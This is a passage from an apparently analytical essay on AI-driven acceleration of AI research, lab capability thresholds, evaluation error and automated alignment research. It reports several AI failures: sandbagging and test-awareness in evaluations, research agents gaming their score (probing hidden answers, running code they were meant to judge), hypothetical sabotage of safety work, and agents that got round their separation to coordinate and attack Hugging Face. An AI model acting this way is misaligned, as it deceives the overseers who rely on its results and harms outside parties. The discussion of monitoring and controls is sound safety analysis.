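If AI doubled the overall pace of progress, it would have sped up the researchers themselves by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If better algorithms normally account for half of progress, and computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that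 range, or four to nine times. Since faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra puts the current speedup in labour at perhaps ten times.

A tenfold speed-up in research would be like giving every researcher ten days of work for each calendar day. That figure is a rough estimate, but Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra notes that if the acceleration keeps compounding, superintelligence would arrive within a year by a naive extrapolation.

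Kwa (2026), who works at METR, had arrived at a smaller number in July from the amount of code merged at Anthropic. Contributors there were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI didn't help with the other half, their output would have risen to about √8, or 2.8, times its earlier level. Kwa then used a formula of Greenblatt's, in which research speed depends on labour and computing power, to estimate that research overall was 1.77 times as fast.

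Kwa settled on about 2.5 times for the researchers, because AI may use more lines of code for the same task and people may write code they don't really need. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

Kwa also points out that a measure of AI's contribution leaves out the growth in computing power. Suppose computing power grew eightfold over two years while AI made researchers 3.5 times as productive. By the same formula, AI alone would have doubled the speed of research, but AI and the added computing power together would have made it about five times as fast. A developer estimating how long the window will last needs the larger number.

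Anthropic has also estimated how much of its research AI leads. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the aim, and *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how staff did them, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated each kind of task, from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no people). At level 4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise.

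By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the trend, in which Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

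The percentage doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, a project would take 74% as long, so research would be about 1.35 times as fast. Even if AI did 90% instantly, the remaining 10% would limit the speed-up to ten times. The rise from February to August is more informative than either month's figure, but it is less convincing because Claude did the rating.

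OpenAI's data seem to show a far larger acceleration. In November, the company published the *pretraining loss* of 13 models on its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

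Loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that OpenAI's models were crossing the window seven times as fast. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

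The capability indexes don't show the same break as OpenAI's loss data. To explain the difference, METR researchers hypothesized in December that some models may be better than others at using longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until the cause is known, the capability indexes are a better guide to how fast AI is moving through the window, because they measure what finished models can do.

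### Reasons to expect a slower crossing

Some sceptics accept that progress has sped up but doubt that AI labour is the reason. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time of its first reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The industry as a whole hasn't doubled its speed twice. Each company may have gained once from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic gaining later. A one-time gain like that would shorten a three-year window to about 18 months but wouldn't keep shortening it.

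The LessWrong user gw makes a similar argument about OpenAI's loss data in *gw's Shortform* (2026). According to gw, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. The model it trained around the time of the break combined two years of research, and later models used computing power the company hadn't yet been able to exploit. On this account, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew METR's graph for Anthropic and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data well.

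METR had access to internal data on pretraining and reinforcement learning that these critics haven't seen, so it was in a better position to rule out their explanations. It may have ruled them out in the parts Anthropic removed. The public data fit several explanations, and only some of them imply that the speed will keep increasing.

Other sceptics expect AI labour to matter a great deal at first and then run into limits. A reply to *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that doubling the labour won't double research output, partly because the extra researchers will sometimes duplicate others' work. It also predicts that investment, which has driven much of AI's growth, will become harder to increase once companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

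Davidson's old formula shows how such a limit could stay hidden. With ρ at −0.5, equal weights and a fixed amount of computing power, it takes about 6 times as much labour to double the speed of research and about 42 times as much to triple it. No amount of labour can quadruple it. If the exponents are equal instead, as in Cotra's calculation, doubling, tripling and quadrupling the speed take 4, 9 and 16 times as much labour. A company that had doubled its speed would have trouble telling which formula applied, but the window could be several times shorter under one than under the other.

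Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly splits the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. The first stage has turned out much stronger than he expected, but his view of the second has changed only a little. Progress twice as fast rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, including some that economists have made, but computing power could still become a limit later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers couldn't discover them without bigger training runs.

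Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before, but he is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow. METR reported no bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis behind that conclusion.

### When faster safety work makes up for lost time

A shorter window doesn't necessarily mean less safety work, because the AIs that speed up capability research can do safety research too. To find out how much work fits into the window, multiply its width by the speed-up in safety research and divide by the speed-up in overall AI progress. For a window three years wide at the 2024 pace, that gives:

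| Speed of AI progress | Length of the window | Safety work done if safety research stays at its 2024 speed | Safety work done if it goes 12 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 pace | 3 years | 3 years' worth | 36 years' worth |
| 4 times as fast | 9 months | 9 months' worth | 9 years' worth |
| 12 times as fast | 3 months | 3 months' worth | 3 years' worth |

If AI progress speeds up, the window gets shorter, and safety research has to speed up by as much to get the same amount done in that time. If safety research speeds up more than AI progress does, it can get more done in the shorter window than it would have in the longer one.

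Bottlenecks could favor safety research, which Anthropic says usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, as IT之家 reports. Suppose AI makes every researcher ten times as productive, but capability research goes only twice as fast because it has to wait for chips. Safety research that hardly needs chips might go nearly ten times as fast. The three-year window would then shrink to 18 months but allow up to 15 years' worth of safety work. However, Lermen, like Dickens, expects AI to speed up capability research more than safety research.

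However much AI labour is available, people still have to decide which results to trust, change a company's plans and perhaps negotiate with other governments. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI researchers could write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time could cover about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of that. AIs can summarise the rest, but then people have to trust the summaries.

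By Greenblatt's figures, two months of work by top-expert AIs would equal eight years of work by 10,000 experts. If people needed six months to check enough of that work to act on it, they would need four more months than they had.

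## Whether a developer can tell where it stands

A short window is also easy to miss. Developers can use it only if they know that their models have entered it and that the next model will still be in it. Carlsmith calls the ability to track and forecast this kind of danger "risk evaluation".

### What the companies test for

AI companies try to work out where they stand by setting *capability thresholds*. Each threshold describes an ability that would make the company's existing safeguards inadequate if a model gained it. The company tests its models for that ability and plans stronger safeguards for any model that has it.

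OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three capabilities: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself. For self-improvement, a model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI won't release a High model without strong safeguards. If a model reaches Critical, the company plans to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

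OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, and any agent that goes well beyond earlier ones, even if only its own staff will use it. It sets no fixed interval between tests. Automated tests come first, and OpenAI chooses in advance which scores indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. Senior staff can then ask for slower studies, such as experiments in a biology laboratory. The critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside organisations tested the company's GPT-5.5 model for dangerous biology and hacking, but none tested it for self-improvement.

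Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AIs that people rely on heavily, and one for automated research. Anthropic will consider the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if it sees or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic revised this definition twice between April and July 2026 and says it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

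Anthropic (2026) describes Google DeepMind's framework as broadly similar to its own. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and uses "early warning" tests that should alert the company before a model reaches one. In the first version of the framework, from 2024, the company aimed to run these tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

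None of the thresholds at Anthropic or OpenAI exactly matches the danger level. The closest is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sorts the risk of losing control of an AI into three tiers. An AI in the top tier beats leading experts at most complex projects, can gain resources while people try to stop it, and may escape human control without monitors noticing. OpenAI describes most of this scheme as exploratory. The thresholds for automated research are closer to the useful level, because an AI that can do AI research can probably do a lot of safety research too. A company could therefore follow its framework fully and still have only a vague idea of where the window ends.

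### How Anthropic's margin changed

Developers can't test a model continuously, so they need a margin for how much it might improve between tests. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) planned to test a model whenever effective compute had increased fourfold, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. To provide the margin, it aimed to design tests that would be triggered at one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the threshold.

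Suppose a model falls just short of setting off the alarm in one test and has four times as much effective compute by the next. It then has two-thirds of the effective compute it would need to reach the threshold, so Anthropic could increase that compute by another 50% while the tests were running. If the tests set off the alarm and stronger security wasn't ready, the company would pause training. If a model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

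The factor of six was the weak point, because nobody knew how to measure it. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the margin. Its methods couldn't give confident predictions, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. It thought these lapses posed little risk, but it dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024.

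| Version of the policy | When Anthropic assesses its models | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | After every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Tests should go off at a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the threshold |
| October 2024 | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of better fine-tuning and elicitation | No number; informal forecasts of how much results will improve before the next full round |
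| July 2026 | In a risk report every 3–6 months, with extra analysis for significantly more capable or riskier models | No number; Anthropic explains how large it thinks the risks are and whether the benefits justify them |

Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter one had pushed its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept one strong protection from the October 2024 version: the company would treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below. If a model was just below a threshold, the company could also limit the next increase to less than fourfold.

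By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automating research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached it, but said such decisions were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy that set the threshold.

Anthropic said it had found a "zone of ambiguity" around thresholds. Its models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time a trial finishes.

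Without a number, outsiders find it harder to tell whether Anthropic is leaving a large enough margin. But the sixfold margin may have made them too confident, because the company couldn't measure it.

### How accurate the tests have to be

Suppose the window runs from the useful level *U* to the danger level *D*, with width *w*. A developer's models are *s* apart, and its tests can be wrong by up to *e* in either direction. (A single scale is again a simplification, since real abilities are uneven.) The developer wants to be sure that it can certify at least one model as being in the window.

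1. If a model scores *m*, its true level could be anywhere from *m* − *e* to *m* + *e*. The developer can certify it only if that whole range is inside the window, so *m* has to be between *U* + *e* and *D* − *e*.
2. The score may be off by as much as *e*, so a model is sure to score in that range only if its true level is between *U* + 2*e* and *D* − 2*e*.
3. This leaves a band of width *w* − 4*e*. If the models are *s* apart, one of them is sure to land in the band only if *s* is no larger than *w* − 4*e*.

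The window therefore has to be wide enough that

*w* ≥ *s* + 4*e*

For example, if the useful level is 0 and the danger level is 3, measured in years' worth of progress, and the tests are accurate to within 0.5, then *w* is 3, *e* is 0.5, and *s* can be at most 1. A developer taking steps of 1.2 might build models at 0.9 and 2.1, both well inside the window. But if the first scores 0.4, its true level could be as low as −0.1, and if the second scores 2.6, its true level could be as high as 3.1, so the developer couldn't certify that either model is in the window.

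Alder's window is 20 points wide and its models are 20 points apart, so its tests would have to be perfect to guarantee success. If it cut its steps to 10 points, the tests could be wrong by up to 2.5 points. If *e* is more than a quarter of the window's width, even small steps can't guarantee success, which then depends partly on luck in the test scores. If *e* is more than half the width, Alder can't certify any model.

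The developer also has to estimate the danger level, which depends on its defences. If that estimate can be wrong by *d* in either direction, the band shrinks by another 2*d*. In the three-year example, an error of three months would cut the largest permissible step from 1 to 0.5.

### Why a model can be stronger than it looks

Test scores can be too low because the testers haven't found the best way to use the model. A model might fail a task when asked directly but succeed if it can write out its reasoning first, run a program, or try several times and keep the best answer. Anthropic admits that some of its early tests left out basic techniques of this kind. Safety training can also hide an ability, because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still know how to carry one out.

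Companies try to close this gap by testing versions of their models that rarely refuse, with the best tools and prompts they have. But people keep finding better techniques after a model's release. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of elicitation as a "lower bound" on what a model can do. A developer might certify that a model is in the window and learn six months later that the same model is past the danger level when given new tools.

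Test results can also be wrong because models may recognise that they are being tested. This mostly affects tests of what a model is inclined to do, like the audits that Leike relies on. Recognising a test doesn't change a model's abilities, but it lets the model choose when to hide them.

Underperforming on purpose is called *sandbagging*. The lowest of OpenAI's three tiers for loss of control already includes models that can tell they are being tested when prompted to consider it, and may subtly underperform when told to. OpenAI says a model in the middle tier could reliably escape detection by many kinds of test.

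If a model sandbags, OpenAI says testers can either find an elicitation method that overcomes it or cautiously estimate the highest score the model would have got if it had tried. Fine-tuning may bring out a hidden ability, but developers need examples of good performance to train on, and they have plenty for writing code but very few for original alignment research.

Sandbagging also undermines the inequality, which assumes that *e* is the same for every model. An AI with bad goals that is past the danger level has a strong reason to score as if it were still in the window, because people would then give it important work without much fear of it. A weaker AI may lack the skill to do this convincingly. Tests could therefore be accurate for years and then fail at the top of the window, where the developer most needs them. Anthropic warns that once AIs do much of the research behind risk assessments,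 people should consider whether the AIs have manipulated much of the key evidence.

### Why one model can have several levels

Even a perfect test measures what a model can do with a certain amount of computing power. The same model can do more if it has longer to think or if people run more copies of it, so it might cross the danger level without any change to its weights.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 attempts and over 99% for 500. Repeated attempts help most when a computer can recognise the right answer and failures do no harm, as in a search for a mathematical proof. They help less with a takeover if people would respond to the first failed attempt. But copies of a model can also divide up a large job, share what they learn, or search for software flaws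 without anyone noticing.

Anthropic's 2023 policy made some allowance for repeated attempts by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. Anthropic reasoned that developers could probably make a model with a 10% success rate much more reliable. By the same formula, such a model has a 65% chance of passing. The company would spend up to about $1,000 on each attempt, roughly the cost of having a human expert work on the task for eight hours.

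A company can go far beyond such a budget, as OpenAI did to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours, which adds up to about 880,000 hours of work, or 100 years. A $1,000 budget would have covered this only if each agent cost about a tenth of a cent per hour. A test that gave one agent a day on the problem might have suggested that the model couldn't solve it.

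Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it would be hard to predict what many cooperating AIs with a lot of resources could do. A capability score therefore means little unless the developer also says how much computing power the model had. Alder-2 might score 60 when one copy works for a day and 72 when 10,000 copies work for a week. If the danger level is 70, Alder could keep the model in the window by limiting how many copies run together and making sure an escaped copy couldn't get more chips.

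Such limits also reduce the benefits, since plans like Greenblatt's rely on thousands of copies working at once. Running that many copies makes a model more helpful and may also make it more dangerous. To find out how dangerous, Alder would have to test the copies together, which would be expensive and might not be safe.

### Forecasting the next model

Developers can test only models that already exist. To keep their AI strong enough to help but too weak to be dangerous, they also have to predict what the next model will be able to do, ideally before training it.

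Developers can forecast some ordinary abilities well. OpenAI predicted how GPT-4 would do on a set of short programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. Dangerous abilities are harder to forecast, partly because they often combine many skills and the tests for them are less reliable. Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method worked, at best, across a fourfold increase in computing power. Anthropic's original margin required predictions across a sixfold increase, which the company concluded it couldn't make with confidence.

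In its 2025 policy, Anthropic asked only for informal forecasts of how well its models would do in the next round of tests, and described forecasting as an open research question. In 2024 it had said that using informal forecasts posed little risk while abilities were improving fairly smoothly, but that it might need numerical predictions later.

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, which gives an idea of how large the errors can be. In the three-year example, a developer with steps of 1 can only just be sure of certifying a model. If its next model were seven months of progress further ahead than planned, the step would be about 1.6, and the developer could no longer be sure.

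OpenAI could give the public little warning about Astra, its then unreleased model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It had rated its previous models no higher than High. In 2025 it had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but 11 days after the announcement it still described changes to the framework as future work.

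### Acting before the evidence is clear

Developers can use a *conservative trigger* without certifying exactly how capable a model is, which means they act as soon as they can't rule out that it is too dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this. Anthropic turned on stronger protections against weapons misuse in May 2025, and says it takes this precautionary approach when it is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI has treated models as past a threshold without direct evidence that they were.

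Conservative triggers tolerate more error than certification does. Suppose a developer trains its next model only if the current score *m* satisfies *m* + *e* + *s* ≤ *D*. The current model's true level is at most *m* + *e*, so the next model can't be above the danger level. When the developer stops, its latest model is somewhere above *D* − *s* − 2*e*. That model is sure to be useful if *w* is at least *s* + 2*e*. The allowance for error is therefore 2*e*, half of what certification needs. With a window *w* of 3 and an error *e* of 0.5, the step *s* can be as large as 2 instead of 1.

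The rule can stop a developer well before the danger level, but a plan that relies on the window can still work if the AI is already useful by then. The rule requires the developer to know the largest possible error in its tests and the largest step in capability it might take. Neither is easy to know, given sandbagging and surprises like Mythos. The developer also has to stop before training the next model, so it doesn't have to halt right at the danger level.

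Acting early can delay development and require extra computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response in August to Astra and to an earlier incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and paused many other uses of Astra until they met new security requirements. Its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

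These drawbacks came with some protection. OpenAI isolated risky work from the internet and set up automated checks for signs that a model was trying to steal data or defeat its safeguards. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. Such measures can raise the capability level at which a model becomes dangerous, so a trigger may help even if it goes off too early. OpenAI also moved safety research into the more secure systems first, which reduced the delay to the research that the window is meant for.

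Even so, OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra under the stricter controls. That is reasonable if the controls were good enough, but OpenAI itself decided whether they were.

A conservative trigger is also less useful for persuading others. Anthropic had hoped that evidence that a model had reached a threshold would convince other companies and governments to act. But it could often say only that it couldn't rule out a danger, which it admits is a weak argument for action across the industry. One company may accept a two-week pause on that basis, but its rivals may want stronger evidence before they give up months of progress.

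Westover expects the pressure to keep going to distort the judgements. He argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of being dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on confusing and disputed arguments, and might end up approving companies' decisions to carry on. Rules that penalise bad results could also discourage companies from running tests in which a model might misbehave, such as hacking tests. Fewer problems would then be detected, giving people a false sense of security.

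The companies' policies also allow them to continue after an alarm in some cases. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. It now says it can't promise to follow its recommendations for the whole industry if other developers don't, because less careful developers might then set the pace. It commits to delaying its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its leading competitors have strong safety measures and it hasn't yet matched them. OpenAI may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI stays more careful than the rival.

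## What present AIs have added to safety work, and what harm they have done

Developers who can't measure exactly how helpful or dangerous their models are can still look at what the models have done. In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that AI agents had beaten them at an alignment research problem. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems without being asked to. Judging by these two events, AI agents helped with safety work slightly before they did harm. But the agents that helped had also cheated, and the attack did little damage.

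### Nine agents and one research problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which OpenAI's Superalignment team had also worked on. The task is to train a strong model well when only a weaker model is available to label which answers are right. The weaker model stands in for people, who may one day have to train AIs smarter than they are.

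Both models in the experiment were small, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. The strong one had to learn which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Let *t* be the weak teacher's accuracy, *s* the accuracy of the student after training with some method, and *c* the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on the correct answers. The method's score is

(*s* − *t*) / (*c* − *t*)

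For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% if trained on correct answers, a method that gets the student to 75% scores 0.75, and one that leaves it at the teacher's 60% scores 0.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. The copies' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour for each copy.

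Each agent came up with its own ideas, trained models to test them, and sent the results to a server that returned a score. The agents shared findings and code with one another. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on the same few ideas and scored much lower, though still almost three times as high as the people had. A fixed workflow also made the agents perform worse, because it stopped them from trying a small test before committing to a large one.

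The comparison somewhat favors the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' time. They were also tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many attempts as they liked. But the agents cost $22 an hour, so a developer can easily pay for seven times as many hours.

The agents' best method also worked on other subjects, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on computer code. Their second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's training system. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, calls the method they tried the agents' most effective, but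 according to the full report it had scored only 0.78 on the original problem. Nobody has reported trying the 0.97 method on a model that large. The failure is weak evidence against the approach, because Wen and colleagues tried only one idea and suspect that they drew out Sonnet 4's preferences too crudely. Still, the 0.97 score applies only to two small models.

The agents also cheated, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer. Another was supposed to judge whether pieces of code were correct, but ran the code instead. Some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. When the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting the number of attempts helped only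 when the limit was extremely strict, around ten attempts in hundreds of hours of work.

The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. They say that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took far less time than coming up with them would have, which is what Christiano expects in almost every field. They don't expect this to last if developers reward agents only for their scores, because the agents may eventually produce methods that work but nobody understands. One possible remedy is to also train agents to explain their work clearly.

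### A weaker model that helped align a stronger one

In a broader experiment in August, Anthropic had Claude train models to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, flattery and privacy violations, one at a time. Several public benchmarks measured each one. Depending on the failure, Claude's methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that Claude hadn't seen while developing them, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

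Anthropic compared these methods with proposals from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while six experienced researchers averaged 20%. But Claude could test and revise its ideas, making more than 150 attempts in one run, while the people couldn't revise theirs. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one, so much of its advantage probably came from persistence. On flattery, 98% of the methods Claude proposed relied on a single technique that people had already published.

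Anthropic also tested whether a weaker model can repair a stronger one, which every plan for a chain of AI researchers requires. It asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, that hadn't yet gone through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's method used about 2,000 training examples, which made it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the full training.

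This is like Alder-2 helping to align Alder-3, and it worked. But Anthropic already knew how to get to 72% and had tests to compare the results. A developer who hands safety research to AIs will want them to solve problems that nobody has solved, including some that have no test. Anthropic also didn't check whether the improvements survive a lot of further reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that made Leike nervous in 2025.

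### AIs that audit other AIs

AI has also become useful for finding out what other AIs do, as in the automated audits behind Leike's optimism. Anthropic used a similar tool, Petri, in the August study to check whether Claude had only taught the models to do well on the benchmarks.

AI monitors can also read far more than people can. Anthropic had Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of the research agents at work, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because when Opus 4.8 tries to misbehave, its written reasoning still tends to reveal it. The written reasoning of later models may not reveal misbehavior as reliably.

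Benchmarks can measure only the faults people have already thought of. In January 2026, OpenAI described a way to look for others. AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for cases where the user's mood got worse, then assess whether the model did anything misaligned to cause it. They group the cases they find to reveal common themes.

All these methods have trouble with a model that can detect that it is being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's own examination of Mythos Preview. In only about 1% of transcripts, the model wrote that it might be in a test, but researchers found signs of this awareness in its internal activity in 29%. When they suppressed those signs, the model misbehaved slightly more. An auditor who read only the model's output would have missed nearly all of this awareness, and some of the good behaviour may have depended on it.

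### Why capability research may speed up more

AIs have made progress only on alignment problems where results can be scored. Anthropic says it chose weak-to-strong supervision because it is "unusually well-suited to automation", and that most alignment problems are much messier. Lermen argues that capability research has a lasting advantage because its results are easier to score. The best score on a popular test of software engineering rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026, and developers can train AIs to code better using tests like that. Nobody has an equally good measure of whether an AI is honest, whether it would seek power if it could, or whether it would let people correct it.

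In mathematics, a reliable check makes AI's work much easier to trust. An AI can write a proof in a language that lets a computer check every step, so people can trust even a long proof without reading all of it. They still have to make sure the computer checked the statement they meant, but that statement is tiny compared with the proof. In alignment, nobody knows how to state "this AI will never deceive us" in a form that a computer could prove.

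Some simple arithmetic shows how this could make safety research fall behind. Suppose AI does the scorable share *f* of some field's work *k* times as fast as people do, and the rest goes at human speed. The field as a whole then goes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

times as fast. If *k* is 10 and 95% of capability research is scorable, capability research goes about 6.9 times as fast. If only 60% of safety research is scorable, it goes about 2.2 times as fast, even though the AI is equally good at the scorable parts of both. With an infinitely fast AI, the figures would be 20 and 2.5. These percentages are invented, and a shortage of chips could hold capability research back much more than this. But they show why an AI that is very good at safety experiments might still leave safety further behind.

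Models can fake high performance on capability tests. Lermen suggests they can't, and in this respect puts the contrast too strongly. Wen and colleagues used a clear numerical score, and their agents repeatedly faked it. A company that rewards cheating on its coding tests will get models that code worse than it thinks, but it will usually find out when customers complain that the software doesn't work. A mistaken belief that a model is honest could last much longer.

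Lermen also mentions questions about what counts as good behaviour, which alignment researchers have to answer before they can measure how often a model behaves well. One example is what an AI should do when two people with authority over it give it conflicting instructions. Capability researchers can mostly ignore such questions.

### Judging the work, and sabotage

Carlsmith considers two ways people could fail to get good alignment research from an AI capable of doing it. They might be unable to judge the work, or the AI might sabotage it.

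People judging a colleague's research can usually assume that she is trying to get the right answer and hasn't just written whatever will please them most. They may have much less reason to assume this of an AI, so they have to rely more on checking the work itself. But researchers already disagree about which alignment research by humans is any good, and Carlsmith thinks that where there is no experiment to run, human thought alone is a "comparatively underpowered" way to judge an answer. Another problem, Lermen points out, is that operators tend to stop double-checking a machine after it has been right several times in a row.

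Carlsmith replies that people can start with experiments and use the results to get better at judging everything else. The AIs he has in mind only need to match the best human experts, so people wouldn't have to judge the work of a superintelligence. He adds that companies will want to solve the same problem for commercial reasons, because AI-written work in many fields is hard to judge. But mistakes in those fields may matter less, and he worries that the commercial solutions could arrive only after AI has automated capability research.

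The 2026 experiments support the first half of his reply. AIs can now do a lot of checkable alignment research cheaply, and some of it, like the work on weak-to-strong supervision, is about how to judge answers that are hard to judge. Nobody has yet shown that the second half works, though Anthropic hopes that better methods of this kind would let people train AIs to evaluate fuzzier work, such as deciding which research projects are worth doing.

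Sabotage is a different problem from the cheating that Wen and colleagues saw, where agents tried to get a high score by whatever means worked. An AI saboteur might produce research that looks good but isn't, or hold back its best ideas. If it did this only on safety work, its other work would give developers no reason to distrust it.

Suppose Alder-2 produces 100 safety results and deliberately spoils ten of them. Reviewers might catch nine of the ten if the results are experiments that Alder's staff can repeat, but only three if they are arguments about how future AIs will behave. In the second case, Alder would be relying on 97 results without knowing that seven of them were spoiled.

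Carlsmith's main defence against sabotage, too, is to start with work that people can check. He also doesn't assume that every AI capable of this research will be a schemer. The study by Wen and colleagues gives a little reassurance, since its agents scored 0.97 out of 1 and so can't have been holding back much. But this doesn't rule out sabotage on work that has no score.

### The attack on Hugging Face

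Hugging Face is a company that stores and shares AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The test ran inside closed-off virtual computers, and the models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Some of these may have been impossible, but the models kept trying to solve them.

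Two METR staff members and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave messages for one another. In less than a week, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

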